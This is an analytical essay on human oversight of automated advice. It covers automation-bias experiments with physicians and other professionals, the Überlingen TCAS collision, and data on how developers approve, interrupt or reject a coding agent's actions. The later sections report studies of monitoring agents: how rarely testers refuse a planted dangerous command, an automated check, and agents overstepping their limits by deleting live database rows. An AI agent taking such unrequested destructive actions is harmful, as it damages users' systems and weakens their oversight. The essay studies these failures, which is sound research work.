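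### Cardiologists and narrowed heart valves

Doctors can reject good advice from modern AI too. Severe aortic stenosis is a dangerous narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Doctors usually recognise it from a large pressure difference across the valve, but the difference is smaller in the *low-gradient* form, which is easier to miss. Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, had five cardiologists each read 200 heart ultrasound scans twice, once with an AI system's assessment and once without, with a four-week break between readings. Experts had already agreed that 100 of the scans showed severe stenosis, and the AI flagged all 100.

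| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases found | 79.4% | 83.8% |
| Severe cases found, high-gradient | 94.0% | 97.4% |
| Severe cases found, low-gradient | 66.4% | 71.7% |
| Average reading time | 6.0 minutes | 4.5 minutes |

Of these improvements, only the shorter reading time was statistically significant. With the AI's help, the cardiologists still missed severe disease in about 81 of 500 readings, although the AI had indicated the right diagnosis every time. Playford and colleagues suspect that long-standing habits explain these misses. One experienced cardiologist's accuracy did not improve. Excluding that reader makes the group's gain in accuracy significant, but the researchers made this comparison only after seeing the results.

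Despite the AI's perfect score, the cardiologists had good reasons to doubt it. The AI also flagged 18 of the 50 scans that showed only moderate stenosis, so a doctor who accepted every flag would have called those severe too. In an earlier test on other American patients, it had found 82.2 per cent of severe cases. The experts had also replaced eight scans that were too poor to judge, which a working clinic cannot always do. The AI's maker, Echo IQ, sponsored the study, and three of the study's five authors work for the company or receive consulting fees from it. The cardiologists did get significantly better at deciding whom to send for further tests, so some patients whose diagnosis they missed might still have had it corrected later.

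### People and machines together

In this study, doctors with AI found fewer severe cases than the AI would have found alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone had already reported a similar pattern in a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, and results were better in tasks that involved creating content, such as writing. Combining the two tended to help when the person was more accurate than the machine and to hurt when the machine was more accurate. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and used systems that are now old, so the averages are mainly of historical interest. The pattern still makes sense, because a less accurate reviewer who often overrules a more accurate machine will usually make the decisions less accurate.

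Designers can limit this loss by narrowing what people may choose. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, recruited 1,600 people to play a simple firefighting game. At each step, the player chose one burning square of a forest to put out, and the fire then spread at random. An AI agent scored every burning square from 0 to 1, and the player could pick only those with

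score + w ≥ best score − ε

where w is a small random boost and ε sets how much freedom the player has. When ε is 1 the player can choose any burning square, and when it is 0 the player must nearly always take the AI's first choice. Players did best when ε was about 0.1. They then did about 30 per cent better than people who played without help, and about 2 per cent better than the AI alone.

The players could refuse the AI's top-rated square, but they couldn't choose one that it rated much lower. This prevented their worst mistakes and still let them correct some of the AI's. They did only slightly better than the AI alone, though, and the researchers call the game a toy. Everything relevant was on the screen, so the players never had important information that the AI lacked. A doctor might have such information, for example that a patient is allergic to every drug on the AI's list, and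 would then need a way to choose something else.

### The Überlingen collision

Aviation is the clearest case in which the argument for refusing less became a rule. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet carrying 69 people and a Boeing cargo plane with two pilots collided near Überlingen, in southern Germany, killing everyone aboard. Both aircraft had TCAS, a system that detects other aircraft and tells pilots how to avoid them. When two equipped aircraft are about to collide, their units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

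The times below come from the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the American aviation regulator.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 43 | Controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | Controller tells the Tupolev again to descend |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

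The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb. The commander answered that the controller was guiding them down, and they kept descending. The controller, working alone in Zurich at two screens ten feet apart, did not know about the TCAS warnings. Maintenance that night had disabled the telephones and a visual collision alert.

The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. Either set of instructions would probably have worked if both crews had followed it. If the Boeing had ignored TCAS and stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart. With 36 seconds left, the Tupolev's crew did not have time to find out what the Boeing was doing and still get out of its way. When a system coordinates several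 people, a refusal that looks sensible to one person can make another's correct response fatal.

The crew had not broken their own rules, since their manual put the controller's instructions first and described TCAS as an additional aid. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the international rules were ambiguous, and national regulators interpreted them differently. Albright (2012), in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, adds that American rules already gave TCAS priority, and that two Japanese airliners carrying 677 people had nearly collided in similar circumstances 17 months earlier. In *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), Germany's BFU named the crew's descent and the controller's late instruction as immediate causes. It also blamed contradictory regulations and the practice of leaving one controller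 on duty at night.

The investigators stressed that the only response TCAS allows to such a warning is to follow it. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets the rules, later made this explicit. Pilots must follow the warning even if a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The exception covers cases such as a damaged aircraft that cannot climb. The rule still requires pilots to refuse a controller's instruction when it conflicts with the warning.

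### Replies and conditions

Most of the studies above count all errors equally, but some do far more harm than others. Let q be the chance that the advice is wrong, given everything the person knows. As in the earlier test for pauses, L is the loss avoided by refusing wrong advice, and B is the benefit lost by refusing right advice. Refusing is better than accepting if

q·L > (1 − q)·B, or equivalently q > B / (L + B)

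If L and B are equal, people should refuse only when the advice is more likely wrong than right. With the earlier invented figures of 1,000 for L and 40 for B, they should refuse once the chance of an error passes about 4 per cent. The clinician who was right in only 75 of 200 disagreements would do more good than harm if the average L were more than 1.67 times the average B. A person can therefore make a system less accurate and still reduce the harm it does.

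High stakes alone, however, are not a reason to prefer the person's judgement, because designers can build the same consequences into the machine's calculations, as Yu and colleagues did for river temperatures. The person also needs information that the machine lacks. This is most plausible for rare disasters. One fatal error among 10,000 otherwise ordinary cases hardly changes a formula's average accuracy, and its developers may have had no earlier example to learn from. But human judgement is equally untested in such cases, so this is an argument for keeping both somebody who can refuse and an independent source of evidence, like Petrov's radar operators.

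A formula may also do worse in use than it did in tests. Grove and Meehl answer that a clinic's own clinicians are untested too. If a formula was 20 points more accurate than clinicians elsewhere and loses 10 points in a new clinic, it is probably still more accurate than the clinicians there. They advise the clinic to use the formula and keep a tally of its hits and misses, which would be informative after a few hundred cases. This is good advice for a clinic whose patients change slowly, but it would not have helped in Kabul in August 2021, where people's behaviour changed within days.

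Refusal may also protect something other than accuracy. Grove and Meehl think it can be unethical to use a less accurate method when a better one is available. Their argument is persuasive for a heart patient, who mainly wants the right diagnosis, but it doesn't rebut the objection that no machine should decide to kill, however accurate it is. Parole falls between these cases. A prisoner may be owed a hearing and reasons, but a board can provide both and still follow the formula in nearly every case.

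The advice to refuse less often is soundest when the machine has a better record than the person on similar cases, it has the facts that decide the case, and wrongly refusing its advice would do about as much harm as wrongly following it. The argument is stronger still when people must coordinate within seconds. People who let a program approve a coding agent's routine actions rely on much the same reasoning, which is weaker if one of those actions could delete a company's records. A person should keep the power to refuse when they may learn a verifiable fact that clearly changes the answer, or when following wrong advice could do far more harm than refusing good advice.

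An organisation can check which description fits by recording the reason for each refusal and what happened afterwards. If the share of refusals that were right is below B/(L + B), staff are refusing too often on average, and the organisation could require them to name a specific fact the system lacks when they refuse. But some refusals make it impossible to observe whether they were right. A parole board that overrules a favourable score and keeps a prisoner in jail never finds out whether that person would have reoffended, and judges who depart from risk scores face the same problem.

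## Whether people reject wrong advice in experiments

Researchers have planted errors in advice given to physicians, bankers, personnel managers and students, so they know, as a parole board does not, which recommendations people should reject. These experiments are the most direct evidence of how often people catch wrong advice, although the participants work on invented cases and see errors far more often than they would with most working systems.

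### Physicians with AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 and later published in NEJM AI. The 44 physicians who took part should have been well prepared, because all had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical references. Half the physicians had access to the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

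*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of these errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that interrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The altered recommendation proposed ALS instead and cited an electrical test of her muscles that was not in the physicians' file. A physician who compared the recommendation with the file could have become suspicious without knowing much about either disease.

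Three physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The average score was 84.9 per cent in the group given sound advice and 73.3 per cent in the group whose advice contained errors. The participating physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second.

The gap between the two average scores is 11.6 points, but the trial reports an effect of 14.0 points, with a margin of error from 8.3 to 19.7. The larger figure is an *adjusted* difference, a statistical model's estimate of how far apart the groups would have been if they had been alike in other respects. With only 22 people in each group, random assignment can easily put more of the stronger physicians in one group. If the group given flawed advice would otherwise have scored 2.4 points higher, for example, the raw gap would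 understate the harm by 2.4 points, and the adjustment would add them back. The adjustment also widens the gap in first-choice diagnoses, from 14.4 points to 18.3. The raw figure is easier to check, and the conclusion is the same with either.

Both figures understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half the recommendations in the flawed group were sound. If physicians did as well on those three cases as the other group did, the whole loss was on the remaining three, at about 23 points. By the same reasoning, they chose the right diagnosis in roughly 62 per cent of the cases with a planted error. Some of these correct diagnoses were not refusals, because the physician never saw the wrong advice. Only about 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

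Bihorac points out that the trial cannot show how much the course helped, because everyone took it. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done with no AI. Other researchers have tested remedies, including a behavioural nudge for 72 AI-trained physicians and asking physicians for their own judgement first, in a trial with recorded heart sounds.

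### Patients who contradicted the label

The physicians in Pakistan had no chance to learn from what happened to their patients. At work, someone who sees many cases might notice from the outcomes that a system is wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 people who said they worked as doctors. Each treated 60 fictional patients who had an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

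| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Judged effectiveness, "high" patients (0–100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Judged effectiveness, "low" patients (0–100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
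| Correct judgement for both | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the drug raised every patient's chance of recovery by 50 percentage points. The average physician withheld it from about 13 of the "low" patients and 3 of the "high" ones, and about five fewer patients recovered because of that difference. In the second, the drug had no effect, but the physicians judged it moderately effective for both groups and more effective for the "high" group.

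Physicians who followed the label also collected less of the evidence that could have refuted it. In the second experiment, they gave the drug to 23 or 24 of the 30 "high" patients on average, and about 16 of those recovered. This could look like success because only six or seven "high" patients went without the drug, leaving few cases for comparison. A physician who withheld the drug more often would have seen that patients recovered just as often without it.

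The label did not fully determine the physicians' decisions. In the first experiment, they still gave the drug to more than half of the "low" patients, and their average judgement of its effect on those patients was almost exactly right. How often they gave the drug did not measurably depend on how reliable they thought the AI was.

Vinas and colleagues concede that some deference may have been sensible. The physicians knew only what the experiment told them about the disease, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Nobody told the participants whether the system had been validated, so many probably assumed it had. This justifies a physician's first few decisions better than those made after 60 patients. The experiments also lacked a group that saw no labels, which would have shown how well physicians judge such a drug unaided. Some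 of the mistakes in the second experiment might have occurred without the labels, because people often credit a treatment when most patients get better.

### Biased diagnoses and simulated strikes

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier and much larger experiment with models that read chest X-rays. In it, 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without AI, 73 per cent of their judgements were right. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3. This result is more informative than the gap in Qazi's trial because the unaided cases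 show that wrong advice made clinicians less accurate than no advice.

Half the clinicians also saw explanations, which were images showing the parts of the X-ray the model had used. The researchers made the biased models' faults obvious. One model, for example, relied on low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with explanations, which was not significantly better than without them, although Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice such faults and stop relying on the model. Nearly 67 per cent of participants had not known that models could be systematically biased, as Healthcare Dive reported, so they were unlikely to look for bias. Qazi's trial has since shown that wrong advice still does damage when physicians have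 been taught to evaluate AI.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, studied a graver decision with less qualified participants. They asked 558 people, who were not recruited for military experience, to imagine directing drone strikes, and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey images for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with an enemy or ally symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random. The participant could then change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

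| | In the laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot had said at the start that it could make mistakes. Its appearance made little difference, and online participants deferred to it in 65.1 per cent of disagreements even when it was an inert machine that displayed its answer in a text box.

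Some of these reversals were corrections, because a robot that disagrees at random is sometimes right. Participants were also less likely to give way when their first answer was correct, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad. Online participants rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Deferring to a better judge is reasonable, and they had little chance to discover that the robot was no better than they were, because nobody told them the right answers. Holbrook and colleagues also acknowledge that the task bears no resemblance to real targeting. It shows how readily people give up an uncertain memory, which is different from an officer rejecting a target after reading a file.

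Later work suggests that people are warier of advice about morals than of advice about memory. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants often questioned whether a robot could understand right and wrong, and none said they had followed its advice blindly. These self-reports may not match how much the advice influenced them.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed reasoning questions with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot with a record of bad advice persuaded them 21 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for one with a good record. Without that feedback, the bad chatbot persuaded them 48 per cent of the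 time and the good one 38 per cent, so they had not learned to tell the two apart.

The physicians in Vinas's study also got feedback, but it was harder to use. A participant who sees the right answer to a physics question knows at once that the chatbot was wrong, whereas a physician has to compare recovery rates across dozens of patients to discover that a drug is useless, because some patients recover without help from the drug. Feedback at work is often similarly hard to interpret, or arrives months later, so Jones's more encouraging result may apply to few overseers.

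### Hiring and lending

Professionals outside medicine also have trouble separating good advice from bad, even when they refuse a lot of it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment for which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

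About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the grades might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no less likely to follow the discriminatory AI than the fair one, but they did not follow either closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps better, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, not much more often than chance. Most of them would have earned more money by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, and the EU Policy Lab (2024), which worked on the project, wrote that overseers had "largely ignored AI advice".

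The discriminatory advice still had an effect. Professionals who decided alone slightly favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, while the generic AI led professionals to discriminate against women and Italian applicants. The generic AI's 477 users made more than 5,700 choices, and a weak influence on each choice was enough to bias the overall result. An employer who looked only at how often staff departed from the AI's grades might conclude that they were judging independently, and miss that their departures did not cancel the AI's bias.

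The discriminatory advice may not have been wrong in the same sense as a false diagnosis. In the researchers' tests, the generic models predicted performance more accurately than the fair ones, at about 91 or 92 per cent against 84.5 per cent. Someone who refused their advice in order to be fair might have lost money. In later interviews with 13 participants, the professionals saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI, which suggests that some did not know which advice they were supposed to refuse.

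### Whether the machine makes a difference

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) raise the main objection to calling these results automation bias, which is that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A trial that compares wrong machine advice with right machine advice therefore may not show any special deference to machines. Qazi's physicians might have done just as badly if the same errors had appeared in a textbook or a colleague's note. The objection also applies to Holbrook's robot experiment, because people who are unsure what they saw defer to other people too.

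A trial could test whether physicians accept wrong advice more readily from a machine by giving them identical recommendations and telling half of them that the advice came from an AI system and half that it came from an experienced colleague. Some of the advice would be right and some wrong, and a third group would work without any. Comparing the advised groups with the unaided one would show how much harm wrong advice does, and comparing the two advised groups would show how much of that harm depends on the AI label. If physicians rejected 50 per cent of wrong advice under either label, there would be no bias towards machines, although half the errors would still get through. If they rejected 60 per cent of wrong advice from a colleague and 40 per cent from an AI, the label would account for the 20-point difference.

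Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, had already run most of this trial, without the unaided group. They gave eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who read such images with less training. The advice was accurate for six cases and inaccurate for two. Human experts had prepared all of it, but half the participants believed it came from an AI. Radiologists were about 40 percentage points less accurate with wrong advice than with accurate advice, and the other physicians were about 38 points less accurate. The supposed source made no significant difference in either group. The radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, but they followed it just as much. The sceptical remarks in *Robots in the moral loop* may likewise be a poor guide to what those participants would do.

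The earlier version of Vinas's experiments also supports the objection. Its participants were ordinary internet users, and the researchers did not describe the classification as an AI's work, but the participants followed it much as the physicians did.

Other comparisons have found small advantages for advice attributed to AI. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a 2023 follow-up to Gaube's experiment that used only correct advice, physicians were more accurate when they believed the advice came from an AI. *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?* (2026) reports that people assessing Olympic sports felt slightly more confident with information labelled as coming from AI than from an expert. Neither result shows that people accept more errors from machines. Being more willing to take good advice from a machine is a benefit, unless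 people also become more willing to take its bad advice.

Changing only the label on advice also leaves out much of what distinguishes a chatbot from a colleague. When Jones and colleagues compared real conversations, participants followed chatbots 83 per cent of the time and human advisers 65 per cent. The human advisers were other participants rather than experts, and they wrote their own arguments, so the chatbots may have argued better. Conversations with a chatbot were also more persuasive than a one-line statement of its answer. If machines are especially able to mislead people, this may be more because they can keep producing fluent explanations than because people trust computers.

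The objection to the name is therefore valid, but it weakens the case against relying on human reviewers much less. A misdiagnosed patient is no better off because a colleague's note would have misled the doctor too. The cause does affect the remedy, since teaching people to distrust machines would not help much if they accept errors from anyone.

### How much wrong advice people catch

Catch rates vary widely even among people who read medical images. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) summarises a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023) describes a pilot study of lung cancer on chest X-rays in which each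 radiologist read images both with and without AI. The table shows how often people gave the right answer despite wrong advice. The rate for Gaube's participants can be calculated from the shares who caught both, one or neither of the two errors they saw.

| Readers and type of wrong advice | Right answers despite it |
|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced radiologists | 20% |
| Mammograms, moderately experienced radiologists | 25% |
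| Mammograms, very experienced radiologists | 46% |
| Chest X-rays, internal and emergency physicians (Gaube) | 38% |
| Chest X-rays, radiologists (Gaube) | 50% |
| Lung cancer, AI misses an abnormality | 67–79% |
| Lung cancer, AI reports an abnormality that isn't there | 14–20% |

Experience helps, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. People are least able to catch a machine's errors where they would make the same ones themselves, as the lung cancer figures show. Without AI, the radiologists missed only 2.7 per cent of abnormalities, so they had a good chance of noticing when the AI had missed one. But they also reported an abnormality in 51.4 per cent of the images that had none, so a false alarm from the AI often matched a mistake they were already inclined to make.

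Gaube and colleagues found that 28 per cent of radiologists rejected both pieces of wrong advice and 28 per cent, whom they call susceptible, rejected neither. But if every radiologist had an even chance of catching each error, about 25 per cent would catch both and 25 per cent would catch neither by luck alone. Two errors per person are therefore too few to distinguish careful radiologists from lucky ones. An employer who wanted to assign this job to people who are reliably good at it would need to test each person on many more errors.

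These rates don't transfer directly to a hospital or a bank. In Gaube's and Qazi's experiments, between a quarter and a half of the advice was wrong, which gave participants more reason to stay alert than people who see one error in a hundred cases. But a doctor at work can examine the patient, order another test and ask a colleague, and has more to lose from a mistake.

People reject some wrong advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, reports that participants agreed with incorrect recommendations less often than with correct ones. A human reviewer who catches half of the errors can therefore be worth having, provided that false refusals do not outweigh the benefit. But a hospital that has not tested its staff does not know whether they catch half of the errors or a fifth. Either way, at least half of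 the errors would reach patients unless something else stopped them.

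## How often people refuse at work

Most workplaces cannot calculate a catch rate because nobody there knows which recommendations were wrong. They can usually count refusals, but that number shows little on its own. In a hypothetical example, two reviewers each handle 10,000 requests from an automated system, including 20 dangerous ones, and each refuses 300. Those totals don't show how many of the dangerous requests each reviewer refused.

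| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 300 (3%) | 300 (3%) |
| Dangerous requests refused | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 15% |
| Harmless requests refused | 282 of 9,980 | 297 of 9,980 |
| d′ | 3.19 | 0.85 |

A manager who sees only the refusal rate cannot tell reviewer A, who lets two dangerous requests through, from reviewer B, who lets 17 through. A low refusal rate can also reflect good reviewing, since a perfect reviewer would refuse only the 20 dangerous requests and approve the other 99.8 per cent.

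A refusal rate is more informative when errors are common, because nobody can catch more errors than they refuse recommendations:

catch rate ≤ refusal rate ÷ share of recommendations that are wrong

If 10 per cent of the requests were dangerous, someone who refused 3 per cent could catch at most 30 per cent of the dangerous ones. In the table, only 0.2 per cent are dangerous, so someone who refused 3 per cent could catch all of them or none. Researchers then need another way to find out which recommendations were wrong. They can plant an error, use a fault that came to light later, or follow up what happened to the people concerned.

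### Approving a coding agent's actions

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent and warned of approval fatigue. The increase may mean that users have become less attentive or that the agent now proposes fewer bad actions.

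Users also control which requests they see, so the 97 per cent figure covers only the requests they were still shown. By June 2026, almost half of those who ran Claude Code from a command line had written a rule that let some commands run without a request. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39 per cent of the time. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely than single actions. That is plausible because a plan is written for a person to read, while requests to run commands can arrive dozens or hundreds of times a day. But a plan also gives people more to disagree with. A developer may reject a sound plan because she prefers a different database, but she has no such reason to reject a command that lists the files in a folder. Many rejections of plans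 therefore neither catch a mistake nor count as false refusals.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about such decisions. They recommend that permission systems distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. A developer who stops an agent from deleting a test file may want it to delete a different file or nothing at all. They also warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may simply be tired.

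*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Reviewing code does not make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished program.

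Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents reported approving actions without close review more often than those who did not. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and face more requests, so knowing about incidents probably doesn't make people careless. Still, the result does not support the idea that people will check more carefully once they know the risks. The developers were volunteers, and Wu and colleagues did not choose them to represent developers in general.

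### One dangerous command

Anthropic paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers to find out whether people notice a dangerous request. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

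Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. An automated check that can approve or block actions in the user's place blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The company reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that the check allowed. The other two numbers in this table were calculated by subtraction.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed |
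|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused about 15 per cent of the commands that the check blocked, but only about 5 per cent of the 116 that it allowed. Requiring approval from both the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only slightly more than the check stopped alone. The case for human reviewers is strongest when people notice what a machine misses, but the commands that got past this check were also harder for people to spot.

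About 17 per cent of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5 per cent of those who had already answered 50 or more requests. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue. But each tester saw only one such command, so some of the drop may come from differences between the two groups, unless when each tester saw it was decided at random. Fatigue cannot be the main reason so few testers refused overall, because about five in six of those who saw the command early approved it.

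Perhaps they could have recognised the danger but were not looking for it. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, describes an online game in which players approve or refuse an agent's commands against the clock. Over more than 40,000 plays, the average player missed one threat in three, and about 35 per cent of players caught them all. The game used different commands and its players expected threats, so its catch rate of about two-thirds is not directly comparable with the 13.6 per cent. But the gap is so large that attention probably accounts for much of it.

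The experiment has important limits. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it. A developer who owns a project may read requests more carefully and know which folders matter, but may also be in more of a hurry. The experiment gives no false-refusal rate for either the testers or the check. The company also sells Claude Code, which is more useful to customers if it can work for hours without stopping to ask.

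Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. When the agent overstepped its limits, a person had usually approved the action explicitly. In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), named after the company's announcement, the software developer Simon Willison agrees that constantly asking people to approve actions does not keep them safe. But he notes that the check still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, and he would like more independent confirmation of the company's safety claims.

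Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. Of the sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3 per cent contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check on. These users were working on their own projects, which partly answers the objection about the testers. However, they had chosen their own mode, and those with riskier work may have preferred to approve each action. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

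On 14 August 2026, the company began making automated checking the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans. It still advises people to do their own review when the agent makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. This advice could be sound even if people usually catch much less than the check does, because they may read more carefully when they get only a few requests and know that each one matters. The experiment did not test this, because even the testers who saw the dangerous command early were answering a stream of routine requests.

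### Stopping the agent and rejecting its work

Developers can also let an agent run and interrupt it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reported that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and the point where it stops.

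The company's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for moments when they need to intervene. If so, users who refuse fewer requests may still be overseeing the agent just as closely. But interruptions would rise somewhat even if users paid no more attention, because a user who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing the next one, while a user who has switched approvals off can only interrupt. People who keep using the product for hundreds of sessions may also differ from those who soon give up.

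Few of the interruptions seem to concern danger. Users most often interrupted the agent to give it missing technical context or corrections, which accounted for 32 per cent of interruptions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Some users stopped it because they had enough help to carry on alone.

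Interrupting works well against errors that develop slowly. A developer who sees an agent rewriting the wrong part of a program can stop it after two minutes and lose only two minutes' work. An interruption would come too late for a command that wipes a database in a second, so someone has to refuse that command beforehand. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of agents' actions through its public interface for developers were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This supports letting agents take most actions without approval and asking people to approve the few that cannot be undone. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions would still take about four irreversible ones.

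Developers also often object after the agent has finished a turn, according to independent data. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users of Claude Code interrupted 4.5 per cent of turns and pushed back after about 46 per cent, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. A language model classified these responses, and developers who volunteer their logs may be unusually demanding.

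| What the developer responds to | How often they object | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A single action, before it happens | 3% of requests | Anthropic |
| A plan, before work begins | 39% of plans | Anthropic |
| Work in progress | 5–9% of turns | Anthropic |
| Work in progress | 4.5% of turns | Baumann and colleagues |
| The result of a turn | About 46% of turns | Baumann and colleagues |

These rates come from different groups and count different things, but the gaps between them are large. Developers object far more often to plans and results than to single actions, probably in part because they know what they asked for and can see whether the program does it. A single command can be harder to judge because its danger may depend on something that isn't on the screen.

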